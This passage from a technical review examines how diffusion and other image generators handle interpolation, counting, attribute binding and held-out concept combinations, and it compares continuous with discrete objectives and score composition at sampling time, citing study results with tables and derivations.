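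These drops partly reflect the same error counted several times. In 65 percent of the images with an unfamiliar position, the four-concept model drew a malformed object that matched no shape, and such an object can easily have the wrong area too. Color may have seemed unaffected because the color rule measures only average color, which can still be correct in a malformed object.

In Liang and colleagues' experiments with crosses, by contrast, an unfamiliar position on one axis did little harm to performance on the other. Each coordinate controlled a separate stripe, whereas position, size and shape all determine the outline of a single object.

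### Why two studies disagree about interpolation

Liang and colleagues concluded that diffusion models interpolate poorly, while Sethi and colleagues found almost perfect interpolation. The two studies can be compared most directly on position, but their tests of it were very different.

| | Crosses (Liang and colleagues) | Circles (Sethi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | one band 6 pixels wide on each axis | gaps of about 1.2 pixels between training positions |
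| Greatest distance to a training value, per axis | 3 pixels | about 0.6 pixels |
| Allowed error | less than 1 pixel per axis | 2 pixels in total |
| Requests that copying the nearest value would satisfy | about a third of the band | all |

The circle test can't show that a model interpolates position, because a model that only copied trained positions would pass it. The size test is better evidence, because copying would satisfy about 70 percent of its requests and the model satisfied 96.8 percent.

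The best evidence of interpolation comes from the arrows. Sethi and colleagues trained three models on angles 30° apart, so the angles halfway between were 15° from the nearest training angle. The models' average errors at these halfway angles were 2.6°, 3.1° and 10.6°. Copying the nearest training angle would give an error of 15°, so the models did interpolate, though not always accurately.

The experiment with arrows also tested a wider gap, between 315° and 45°. This 90° gap has training angles on both sides, because angles form a circle and the model received each one as a sine and a cosine. The researchers treat the missing angles as extrapolation, but the task is much like filling the missing band in the experiment with crosses. Only four of ten models filled the gap reliably. Read this way, both studies found that interpolation works across small gaps and becomes unreliable across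 large ones. Liang and colleagues saw the same decline when they widened a single band.

Wiedemer and colleagues found that even their network with separate components failed exactly where a range of positions was missing from training. Their theorem doesn't cover such gaps, because it requires every value to appear in training. The distance between training values also matters for models without conditioning. According to *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), models trained on separate clusters of numbers sometimes generated numbers between neighboring clusters. How often this happened depended partly on the distance between the clusters. This interpolation was an error, because the training distribution had almost nothing between the clusters.

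Differences in conditioning probably don't explain the disagreement about position, since both studies supplied the coordinates as numbers. But they can matter in other cases. When Sethi and colleagues described angles in sentences instead of numbers, accuracy on unseen angles inside the training range fell from 100 to 60.9 percent, even though copying the nearest training angle would have satisfied every request.

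Architecture may also have contributed. Liang and colleagues used a U-Net, which failed to fill the 90° gap in Sethi and colleagues' experiments. Training both architectures on the same positions, with gaps from 1 to 10 pixels and an allowed error well below half the gap, would show how much of the difference remains.

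## Generating several objects at once

Most of the pictures in the earlier experiments showed a single object, so a list of concept values was enough to describe them. With two objects, the description also has to specify which values belong to the same object. Suppose someone asks for a red circle and a blue square, and the model draws a blue circle and a red square. Both colors and both shapes are present, so separate probes for color and shape could miss the error. The model has to attach each color to the right shape, which researchers call attribute binding. It also has to draw the right number of objects and put each one in the right place.

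*Color Bind* (2025) found that large text-to-image models tend to swap colors between objects or let one object's color leak into another. On a standard benchmark, such models are right more than 80 percent of the time when the prompt names one object, but often less than 50 percent of the time when it involves several. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues cite these figures in *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, where they look for the cause in the training data. They built a synthetic dataset called MOSAIC and trained small models on it from scratch.

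### Three tasks with spheres and cubes

A 3D graphics program draws the MOSAIC scenes from above, and no object hides another. There are three tasks.

| Task | Scene | What the label specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | one sphere and one cube | a color for each, out of ten |
| Spatial relations | a brown sphere and a second sphere | the direction from the brown sphere to the other, out of ten |
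| Counting | one to ten identical spheres | the number of spheres |

Jeong and colleagues trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, each with about 90 million weights, on images compressed by a pretrained network. Each label was a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the requested value, and a small encoder learned to turn the labels into input for the diffusion model. Classifiers scored 50 generated images per request. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on real scenes that had been through compression, so compression can't explain the errors below.

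In the first regime, the training set had between 2,000 and 100,000 images and included every value, either equally often or with some much more common than others. In the second, the researchers withheld some combinations from training.

### More data made counting worse, then better

When every value appeared in training, both networks exceeded 90 percent accuracy on attribution and spatial relations at every dataset size, whether or not the data were balanced.

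Counting accuracy was nearly perfect with 2,000 images, fell sharply with 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered with 100,000, when the standard model reached 96 percent on balanced data. With 10,000 images, even the best checkpoint drew ten spheres correctly only 44 percent of the time, although it always got a single sphere right.

The models trained on 2,000 images succeeded by copying. Jeong and colleagues counted a generated image as memorized if its pixel distance to the closest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second closest. Nearly all the images these models generated met that definition. With 10,000 training images, the models could no longer memorize them all but had not learned to count in general.

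Accuracy with 10,000 images also declined during training. It peaked after about 2,000 steps, and by step 20,000 the model was drawing too few objects. The pictures stayed sharp and the training loss kept falling, so neither sharpness nor loss revealed the decline. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found that common measures of image quality don't consistently detect wrong counts.

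It is less certain that 100,000 images prevent this decline. Each training step used 2,048 images, so the model with 10,000 images had made about 410 passes through its training set when its accuracy peaked. The model with 100,000 images reached that number only at the end of training. A larger dataset may partly postpone the decline, but finding out would require much longer training.

Balancing the data made little difference. Jeong and colleagues conclude that imbalance is not the main problem, but they tested only a mild imbalance, with the most common value making up 22.6 percent of the images in the skewed sets and the rarest 3 percent. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply only below about 1 percent, so the two results are compatible. Real captions can also be more uneven. In a large web dataset, Jeong and colleagues found "in front of" more than ten times as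 often as "left of".

Stable Diffusion 3 is worse at drawing larger numbers of objects, which are also rarer in the captions of the same web dataset. Rarity can't be the whole reason, though, because the small models had more trouble with large numbers even on the balanced sets, where every number was equally common.

### Crowded scenes and exact numbers

Jeong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to scene complexity. A counting picture can contain ten objects, while the standard pictures for the other two tasks contain two. To test this explanation, they duplicated the spheres and cubes in the attribution task and added blue spheres to the spatial task, so that pictures contained up to ten objects. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell on both tasks, though less than it had for counting. The diffusion transformer performed better than the U-Net.

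Crowding also seems to hurt large models. *SANEval* (2026) tested six image generators and found that their average score for giving objects the right color fell from 0.62 with one object to 0.41 with more than ten. The average score for shape fell from 0.37 to 0.13.

In the counting task, an extra sphere makes a picture wrong. But the labels in the crowded tasks don't state how many objects there should be, so a picture with an extra sphere can still be correct.

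The researchers also made counting easier by confining the objects to ten fixed cells. Accuracy rose at every dataset size. The improvement also appeared in a more realistic version with cars, textured backgrounds, written prompts and a model about twice as large:

| Training images | Cars placed freely | Cars placed in cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 99.8% |

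Jeong and colleagues take this as evidence that a simpler spatial structure helps models count. But the cells also remove most of the need to count. One object always went in the first cell, two in the first and second, and so on, so the model could learn ten fixed layouts, one for each number, without counting. Filling randomly chosen cells would be a better test, since five objects could then occupy the ten cells in 252 ways while staying apart.

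Several other changes did not solve the problem. Models with 40 million and 200 million weights showed the same dip at intermediate dataset sizes, and mixing objects of different shapes, sizes and colors made counting harder. With 10,000 images, the label encoder also came to represent different numbers almost identically. The researchers tested whether this caused the decline by using a frozen encoder that they had already trained to tell the numbers apart, but accuracy still declined.

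Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 images per task lowered the training loss for both tasks, but accuracy rose for spatial relations and fell for counting. This only partly matches the results from the small models, which with 2,000 images counted almost perfectly by memorizing. The large model may have got worse at counting for a different reason.

All these tests used only object counts that had appeared in training. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* instead tested whether models could generate more objects than any training image contained, and found that they could in some settings but not in others.

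### Withholding combinations

A test of held-out combinations needs two concepts, so Jeong and colleagues added ten sphere colors to the spatial and counting tasks. This gave each task a ten-by-ten grid of combinations, from which the researchers withheld one, three, five or eight diagonals. Each diagonal contains ten combinations and includes every value of both concepts once, so all the values remained in training. The total number of images stayed almost the same, so the models saw more images of each remaining combination.

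Accuracy on held-out combinations fell on all three tasks as the researchers withheld more of the grid. It fell least for attribution and most for spatial relations. Larger training sets helped but did not stop the fall, and longer training did not help because accuracy had leveled off. On combinations seen in training, the models remained accurate at attribution and spatial relations throughout. Counting was less reliable even on these combinations, though it improved with more data.

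The errors also differed between tasks. With half the grid withheld, the model tended to replace a color with a similar one, such as purple with red or blue, and to draw one object too many or too few. Its errors in direction were scattered widely.

Withholding eight diagonals leaves 20 combinations, in which each value has two partners. These combinations still link all the values in a single chain, so they would determine every missing combination under the assumptions of *Compositional Risk Minimization*. The steep decline shows that linking the values this way is not enough for an ordinary diffusion model.

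Jeong and colleagues conclude that attribution is the easiest of the three to recombine and spatial relations the hardest. The layout of the withheld combinations may have contributed to this order. The researchers removed neighboring diagonals, which withheld adjacent directions and numbers for each color. With five diagonals withheld, red spheres appeared in training only at directions between 36° and 198°, and only in groups of two to six. An image of ten red spheres would therefore also be more crowded than any red scene the model had seen. These gaps are more like the withheld regions in the experiments of Liang and colleagues than a scattered set of missing pairs. Withholding the same number of combinations at random would show how much of the difference between tasks remains without this layout.

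Attribution was also easier because the sphere and the cube each had their own color label, so the model didn't have to infer which color belonged to which object, as it would from text such as "red circle, blue square".

In a more realistic version, the model had to draw two objects, which could partly hide each other, from ten categories such as dogs, couches and laptops. Accuracy on held-out pairs again fell quickly as the researchers withheld more of them, and the model often drew only one object. The first diagonal they withheld contained all the same-category pairs, so the model never saw two laptops together. When it draws one laptop instead of two, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to combine concepts or to count.

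### Does the text encoder do the binding?

Most of these models received labels instead of sentences, so the main experiments can't show how much a text encoder adds to the failures of large models. Jeong and colleagues also ran a version with prompts such as "A photo of ten blue spheres", encoded by CLIP. Accuracy on held-out combinations improved noticeably, about as much as with a separately trained and frozen label encoder, but it still fell as they withheld more combinations.

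In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) compared text encoders more directly. They trained small diffusion transformers on 10,000 pictures of two shapes, one red and one blue, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". Some models received a fixed random code for each word, with or without information about word order. Others used CLIP or T5, pretrained encoders that mix information between the words of a sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct images for the largest models. The last column shows results for captions with "the" added before the second object, which the training captions never had.

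| Text encoding | Shapes | Binding | Relation | Relation with "the" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes with word order | 87.7 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| Random codes without word order | 85.9 | 41.5 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| T5 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 80.6 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 78.2 |

The model in the second row receives all the concepts but not how they belong together. The words in "red square above blue circle" fit four pictures, since either shape can be red and either can be on top. Two of the four have the right colors on the right shapes, and only one of those also has the right arrangement. A model that drew the right shapes 86 percent of the time and guessed their colors and arrangement would score 43 percent on binding and 21.5 percent on relations, very close to the measured results.

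During training, the models learned colors first, then shapes, then binding, and finally spatial relations. The scoring probably accounts for part of this order. A picture can't pass the binding test without the right colors and shapes, and the relation test compares the positions of objects that already have the requested properties. The small blue triangle appeared late for the same reason, because it required several separate successes and their rates multiply.

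Wang and colleagues also traced how the models placed the objects. With random codes, one part of the attention mechanism used the relation word to mark a region of the canvas, and another part later used the shape word to draw the shape there. Disabling the first part cut accuracy on relations from 67 to 33 percent. Hiding the relation word from the T5 model made little difference, because T5 had already mixed the relation into its code for the second shape word. Adding "the" changed that code, and the model put the objects in the wrong places. A harmless change of wording can therefore affect two models very differently even when they score similarly on familiar captions.

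Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, attribute more of the ability to combine concepts to the image network. They replaced each word's code with its average over unrelated sentences in which the word had the same position. This keeps the word's meaning and position but removes what the rest of the prompt contributed. In a synthetic test based on the work of Wang and colleagues, a diffusion transformer's pictures were no worse with these reduced codes than with the full T5 codes in 68 percent of comparisons, versus 26 percent for a U-Net using the same encoder.

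Spingarn and colleagues conclude that diffusion transformers mostly infer sentence structure themselves. This seems to conflict with the T5 model that took the relation from the second shape word. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because "no worse" includes cases where both pictures are wrong, and the reduced codes still gave a worse picture about a third of the time. Scoring binding and relations separately with the reduced codes would show which the transformer can recover from word order alone.

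## Diffusion compared with other generative training objectives

Most of the experiments so far used diffusion models, so they can't show whether diffusion itself helps a network combine concepts. In October 2025, Farid, Sahay and colleagues examined this in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* by repeating the shape, color and size test of Okawa and colleagues with four kinds of image generator. The three that predict continuous numbers drew held-out combinations far better than the fourth, which picks codes from a fixed list.

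The training set contained four of the eight combinations, with 1,500 images of each. The researchers trained their probes on all eight, so unfamiliar combinations could not cause probe errors.

### Four ways to predict a picture

The models work on compressed images. A separate network, the tokenizer, turns an image into a small grid of vectors and can turn such a grid back into an image. One kind of tokenizer, the VQ-VAE, also rounds each vector to the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors. The image then becomes a grid of entry numbers, called discrete tokens. Another kind, the VAE, leaves the vectors unrounded.

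- **MaskGIT** hides part of the grid and gives every codebook entry a probability at each hidden position. To generate a picture, it starts with the whole grid hidden, fills in the positions it is most confident about, and repeats.
- **GIVT** also hides part of the grid, but it predicts the hidden vectors themselves, using a mixture of Gaussian distributions for each.
- **MAR** hides part of the grid and uses a small diffusion network to remove noise from each hidden vector separately.
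- **DiT**, the diffusion transformer, hides nothing. It adds noise to the whole grid and learns to remove it.

MaskGIT and GIVT differ in what counts as a good guess. Suppose that the correct vector at a hidden position is $z$, and that its codebook entry is $k$. The losses at that position are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaskGIT}} = -\log p_\theta(k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{GIVT}} = -\log \sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)$$

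where GIVT predicts the weights $\pi_j$, centers $\mu_j$ and widths $\sigma_j$ of its Gaussians. If $k$ is 17, MaskGIT gains nothing by giving a high probability to entry 18, even if the two entries look almost the same. GIVT's loss falls as its centers approach $z$, so a near miss costs less than a large error.

The four models form a chain in which neighbors differ in one main respect.

| Comparison | What changes | Result on held-out combinations |
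|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT to GIVT | codebook entries become continuous vectors | large improvement |
| GIVT to MAR | a diffusion loss replaces the Gaussian mixture | smaller improvement |
| MAR to DiT | noise on the whole grid replaces masking | both models succeed |

MAR successfully combines concepts even though it uses masking, so masking doesn't prevent a model from doing this. GIVT improves on MaskGIT without diffusion, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on it. Farid and colleagues conclude that the decisive difference is whether a model's predictions are continuous or discrete.

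### Results on shapes, faces and video

On the flat shapes, DiT drew 99.0 percent of held-out combinations correctly at concept distance 1 and 96.9 percent at distance 2. MaskGIT got 52.4 and 0.7 percent right, although it drew 85.6 percent of trained combinations correctly. Guessing would be expected to get one in eight right, far more than 0.7 percent, so MaskGIT consistently drew something else. The paper plots learning curves for GIVT and MAR but doesn't list their final accuracies.

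The curves also show that DiT learned the held-out combinations gradually with VAE vectors and more abruptly with a VQ-VAE, though it ended at a similar level. How suddenly an ability appears therefore depends partly on how the images are encoded, even when the concepts and scoring stay the same.

The test on three-dimensional shapes used 240 combinations of ten colors, three shapes and eight sizes. The researchers split each concept's values into two groups, which gave eight groups of combinations, and trained the models on four of them. DiT scored 100 percent on every group. MaskGIT averaged 95 percent on the trained groups and 67 percent on those at distance 1, and scored 30 percent at distance 2. The last score is much higher than its 0.7 percent on flat shapes, possibly because the four trained groups contain 79 percent of the combinations (190 of 240), compared with half in the flat-shape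 test.

For celebrity faces, the researchers generated 100 images of the combination at distance 2 and used an image-recognition network to find the most similar real photographs. The closest photograph showed the requested combination for 27 percent of DiT's images and 21 percent of MaskGIT's, but with so few images this difference could easily be due to chance. Using the five closest photographs widened the gap to 36 versus 16 percent. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) gives clearer evidence. DiT and MaskGIT were almost equal on trained combinations, at 110 and 114, but scored 119 and 162 on held-out ones.

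The synthetic videos showed several stationary cubes and spheres with others moving among them. DiT and MAR again did much better than MaskGIT at distance 2. When asked for large red cubes, MaskGIT produced the right colors but had trouble matching them to the right shapes.

The researchers also trained models on real driving videos, leaving out right turns by day and left turns at night. On the same kind of nearest-neighbor test, a continuous model produced the intended combinations 47 and 43 percent of the time, and a discrete one 18 and 14 percent, close to the 17 percent expected by chance. But the discrete model's videos were also much less realistic in situations it had trained on, so its low scores may reflect poor video generation in general as well as difficulty with new combinations.

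### Incomplete and imprecise labels

DiT's success on the flat shapes also depended on good labels. The conditioning vector gave each object's actual hue and size, although the experiment counted only two values of each. Farid and colleagues then degraded the labels during training. In one version, they replaced the exact numbers with zeros and ones. In another, they omitted each concept with 10 percent probability.

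With three concepts, this still leaves 73 percent of the labels complete, but DiT failed on several held-out combinations. For example, it drew a large red triangle when asked for a large blue one. The zeros and ones made its results less stable, and the two changes together harmed them most.

Omissions are probably harmful for the same reason as the masked captions in Park and colleagues' experiment. Every triangle in the training set is red, so training on labels that leave out the color encourages the model to associate triangles with red.

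Using zeros and ones as labels removes a different clue. The red triangles vary slightly in shade, so exact labels contain evidence that the color number controls the color of triangles as well as circles. That evidence disappears if every red triangle has the same color label. But Okawa and colleagues used zeros and ones, and their model still learned all eight combinations.

Written prompts are imprecise and often incomplete. The table shows the percentage of correct flat shapes when the researchers replaced the numbers with sentences encoded by CLIP.

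| Model and labels | Trained | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, numbers | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| DiT, full sentences | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| DiT, sentences with omissions | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, numbers | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| MaskGIT, full sentences | 84.1 | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| MaskGIT, sentences with omissions | 85.2 | 19.9 | 0.3 |

Sentences made the task harder for DiT even on trained combinations, where it did worse than MaskGIT. When the sentences left out some concepts, DiT still did clearly better than MaskGIT at distance 1, but both models almost always failed at distance 2.

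### Why continuous prediction might help

Farid and colleagues link their result to several theorems, including the one by Wiedemer and colleagues, that guarantee correct pictures of new combinations under certain conditions. These theorems concern smooth functions, and their proofs use derivatives to show that what a model learns about a concept in one setting carries over to another. The proofs don't apply directly to a discrete choice between codebook entries. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove a discrete model can't combine concepts, and that their own transformers don't exactly meet the theorems' assumptions either.

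Existing work on simple networks shows that those trained with squared error tend to continue a trend in a straight line beyond the training data. Training a classifier instead favors a wide margin between categories. MaskGIT chooses codebook entries, which is a form of classification, but it is unknown whether either tendency explains how these larger models behave.

A more specific explanation is that MaskGIT may not have been trained to predict the codebook entries it needs. In the flat-shape training set, all the blue objects are circles, so no picture contains a blue corner. If the codebook has an entry for blue corners, that entry is never the correct target during training, and MaskGIT's loss lowers the entry's probability at every position. A model that predicts vectors could still produce a suitable one by combining what it has learned about blue and about corners. Counting the codebook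 entries that occur only in pictures of held-out combinations would help to test this explanation. If MaskGIT failed just as badly when there were no such entries, the failure would need another explanation.

### An added objective for MaskGIT

If discrete prediction is the problem, adding a continuous training target should help. Farid and colleagues added one based on JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture, a method in which a network learns to predict its own internal representations. They took the activations of MaskGIT's middle layers at some positions in the grid and trained a small extra network to predict the activations at other positions from them. The total loss is

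$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MaskGIT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{JEPA}}$ is the squared error of these predictions and $\lambda$ is 0.6. During each update, the targets stay fixed, so that the model can't reduce the error simply by making them easier to predict. MaskGIT still generates pictures by choosing codebook entries.

The addition improved accuracy on held-out flat shapes, especially at distance 2, but accuracy remained below that of the continuous models. On faces, the share of images whose closest photograph showed the requested combination rose from 21 to 31 percent. The distance between generated and real images fell from 162 to 121 for held-out combinations and hardly changed for trained ones.

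On synthetic video, the gain depended on which layers the researchers applied the new loss to. The best accuracy at distance 2 was 26 to 28 percent with one layer, 37 to 38 percent with two, 54 to 56 percent with three and 47 percent with four. These figures are the highest each model reached on the held-out combination. Choosing layers by these results tunes the model on the test, so the gain would probably be smaller on a combination not used to choose them.

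The researchers switched off attention heads (the units that pass information between positions) one at a time to see how the extra loss changed the network. With the extra loss, fewer heads affected several concepts at once, and the neurons that mattered most for different combinations overlapped less.

They then switched off neurons associated with either color or shape and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost at distance 2.

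| Model | Neurons switched off | Loss when color varied | Loss when shape varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT with JEPA | color | 38 | 5 |
| MaskGIT with JEPA | shape | 6 | 41 |
| Standard MaskGIT | color | 18 | 15 |
| Standard MaskGIT | shape | 14 | 17 |

In the model with the extra loss, switching off either group of neurons mostly hurt the matching concept, which suggests that this model handled color and shape more separately. The standard model is harder to interpret because its accuracy was lower to begin with. If it started at about 20 percent, switching off either group would have left it close to zero, and the drops in accuracy would look similar even if the neurons had separate roles.

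The experiment compares only two versions of MaskGIT, so it doesn't show whether GIVT, MAR and DiT succeed because they keep concepts apart. The improvement also doesn't prove that the new target had to be continuous, since any additional prediction task might have helped. Training the same layers to predict discrete categories of activations would be a useful control.

### How well the comparison isolates the cause

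The tokenizer is unlikely to have caused MaskGIT's failure, because DiT and MAR both generalized whether they used a VAE, a VQ-VAE or no tokenizer. But in the main experiments, the continuous models received the VQ-VAE's vectors before rounding, while MaskGIT received the indices of the codebook entries they were rounded to. Going from MaskGIT to GIVT therefore changes the model's input as well as its output and loss. Farid and colleagues treat these as a single change because each loss works only with its own kind of data. In the video experiments, which partly separate these changes, DiT received learned vectors representing the rounded tokens and still generalized.

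The problem also persisted when the researchers changed the order in which MaskGIT fills in hidden positions, and when they tried a discrete model that generates tokens one after another.

Poor tuning or too little training could also make one model look worse than another. DiT was more sensitive to the learning rate with a VQ-VAE, and in the cube experiment the hardest combination appeared long after the trained ones. On flat shapes, MaskGIT had not fully learned even its training combinations. The three-dimensional shapes are better evidence of a specific weakness, because MaskGIT drew 95 percent of the trained groups correctly but only 30 percent at distance 2.

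Image quality may also confound the comparison, because the probes recognized shape and size less well in blurred or noisy pictures, and the MaskGIT pictures the researchers inspected looked worse than DiT's. But it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When the probes accepted one of MaskGIT's concept values, their confidence was above 90 percent in about three quarters of cases.

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* now describes continuity as one of two factors "strongly associated with" DiT's success, the other being complete labels. Its project page calls continuity "the key factor", but the paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

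### Evidence from other studies

*Fluid* (2024) had already found an advantage for continuous tokens in much larger text-to-image models. Among models that generate a picture piece by piece, those that predicted continuous tokens in random order performed best, and the researchers scaled this design to 10.5 billion parameters. The study measured general image quality and how well pictures matched their prompts, but it did not withhold known combinations from training. It is therefore stronger evidence for continuous prediction than for this explanation of compositional generalization.

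A continuous objective is not sufficient for a model to learn to combine concepts in new ways. Sethi and colleagues trained diffusion transformers on only 8 of 32 combinations of shape and color, and the models failed on most of the held-out combinations. In *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, neither longer training nor a better label encoder solved the problem. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) concludes that ordinary conditional diffusion models struggle to extrapolate to new combinations when only the sampling procedure combines the conditions, and recommends changing the architecture or the training instead.

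Discrete prediction doesn't always prevent generalization either. Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic transformers and Favero and colleagues' grammar models could handle new combinations of discrete symbols. MaskGIT may therefore have failed because of how its tokens divide up a picture, and not just because they are discrete.

Discrete codes can even be useful as input to a diffusion model. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers combined the codes of two reference images and obtained more varied blends than with continuous codes. The diffusion model's output was still continuous, so this result doesn't contradict the four-model comparison. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2026) is closer to MaskGIT's case because its model generates discrete tokens. It uses a sampling rule to combine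 several conditions during generation, so a correct picture wouldn't show that the network had learned to combine the concepts itself.

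## Combining separately conditioned scores when sampling

In most of the experiments so far, a single network received the whole request, including the unfamiliar pairing. Another approach is to give the network only requests that appeared in training, such as "blue" and "triangle", separately, and add the resulting scores at every denoising step. The sampling rule then combines the concepts, so the network never receives the new pairing as a request.

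### The rule for adding scores

Suppose that a picture $x$ should satisfy the conditions $c_1$ to $c_n$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid x)$$

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, assume that the conditions are independent given the picture. The last factor then splits into a product of the terms $p(c_i\mid x)$. Bayes' rule also says that each of these terms is proportional to $p(x\mid c_i)/p(x)$, so

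$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\;\propto\; p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x\mid c_i)}{p(x)}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the unknown constant. Writing $s$ for the score gives

$$s(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)=s(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[s(x\mid c_i)-s(x)\bigr]$$

Each bracketed term is the change that one condition makes to the unconditional score. The rule therefore needs a model that can also estimate the unconditional score, which a network can learn if training sometimes omits the condition.

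The independence assumption requires only that someone who can see the picture learns nothing more about the shape from being told the color. Color and shape can still be related in the training data. The assumption is trivially true of a clear picture, but not of a noisy one.

With one condition and a weight $w$, the rule becomes classifier-free guidance, the standard way of making an image generator follow its prompt more closely:

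$$s(x)+w\,\bigl[s(x\mid c)-s(x)\bigr]$$

A weight of 0 removes the condition's effect, 1 gives the ordinary conditional score, and anything larger exaggerates the effect. This guidance helped Park and colleagues' circle model only after the turn in its learning path. Liu and colleagues allow a separate weight for each condition.

### Placing several objects

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of simple three-dimensional objects. They trained a diffusion model on 30,000 pictures of one to five objects, and each picture's label gave the position of only one object. To request several positions, they added the scores for each position. In a second experiment, the label described a relation between two objects, such as a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder. A classifier checked 5,000 pictures for each number of conditions, and a picture counted as correct only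 if it met every condition.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The expected values are what accuracy would be if each condition failed independently at the rate measured for a single condition.

| Conditions | Positions | Expected | Relations | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | | 60.4 | |
| 2 | 59.2 | 74.7 | 21.8 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 2.8 | 22.0 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that the method beat the alternatives on positions. The best alternative, which combined energy-based models (networks that give likely images a low energy), got only 7.3 percent right with three positions. But the method's accuracy fell faster than independent errors would explain, so combining the scores caused additional errors.

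A standard diffusion model given the positions without score addition scored zero with three positions. It also scored less than 1 percent with one position, so the zero is weak evidence about its ability to combine them.

The paper describes the method as generalizing to a larger number of objects, but the training pictures for these positions already contained up to five objects. Requesting three positions at once was new.

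### The wrong target at every noise level

The derivation gives the correct score for clean pictures, but a diffusion model works mostly with noisy ones. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains why adding the two models' scores fails for noisy pictures. Sampling from a product of two distributions requires the score of the distribution obtained by multiplying them and then adding noise. Adding the models' scores instead gives the score of the distribution obtained by adding noise to each and then multiplying, which is a different distribution.

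Two one-dimensional Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1 show that the order of multiplying and adding noise matters. (This example leaves out the unconditional term.) Multiplying Gaussian densities adds the inverses of their variances, so the product has variance 1/2, and adding noise of variance 1 then raises it to 1.5. If the noise is added first, each variance rises to 2, and multiplying reduces it to 1.0.

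| Noise variance | Noised product (needed) | Product of noised densities (obtained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 5.0 |

The score of such a Gaussian is $-x/v$, where $v$ is its variance. At noise variance 1, the summed score therefore pulls samples toward the center 1.5 times as strongly as it should. With more noise, this factor approaches 2.

These errors remain in the final samples. In the sampling loop of Ho and colleagues, the scaling keeps the variance of each noised Gaussian at 1, so each model contributes a score of $-x$ and the sum is $-2x$. Each small step that adds noise of variance $\beta$ then changes the variance of the samples from $v$ to about $(1-3\beta)v+\beta$. Even with perfect models, the variance settles at 1/3 instead of the correct product's 1/2, so the samples are too tightly clustered.

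The derivation relies on color and shape being independent given the noisy picture. If all the blue objects in the training set are circles, learning that a very noisy picture shows something blue also makes a circle more likely, so the assumption is false and the derivation fails.

Du and colleagues point out that guidance with a weight above 1 has the same flaw. The weighted score matches that of a distribution in which the condition counts more heavily, but only at zero noise, even though people often describe guidance as sampling from that distribution.

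### Extra sampling steps

The summed scores are still usable, because they are the correct scores for a different series of distributions. At each noise level, they belong to the product of the noised densities, and at zero noise this is the product that one wants. Du and colleagues therefore keep the noise level fixed for several steps, let the sample settle into that level's distribution, and only then lower the noise. The simplest version uses Langevin dynamics:

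$$x \leftarrow x+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,s(x)+\eta z$$

Here $s$ is the summed score, $\eta$ sets the step size and $z$ is new Gaussian noise. In the example with two Gaussians, enough small steps at noise level zero bring the variance to the correct 1/2, whatever its starting value.

They also tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the sample momentum so that it travels farther between random changes of direction. Either method can include a Metropolis correction, a test that rejects some moves to remove the error caused by finite step sizes. The test compares probabilities, but a standard diffusion model supplies only their gradients. The researchers therefore trained networks that output an energy, and obtained the score by differentiating it.

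On two-dimensional points, the extra Langevin steps clearly improved the samples. One model had learned a ring of clusters and the other a narrow vertical strip, so the product should lie where they overlap. The average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product (higher is better) was −6.47 with ordinary sampling and 1.79 with Langevin steps. An ordinary sampler with enough additional noise levels to use the same amount of computation reached −2.92, so more computation explains only part of the gain.

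The evidence from images is harder to interpret. Du and colleagues trained models on pictures of one to five cubes, again labeling the position of one cube per picture, and then combined up to five positions. All samplers used the same number of score evaluations for a given number of cubes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network and sampler | 1 cube | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
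| Standard, ordinary sampling | 70.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 57.4 |
| Standard, Langevin | 75.0 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| Standard, Hamiltonian | 79.1 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
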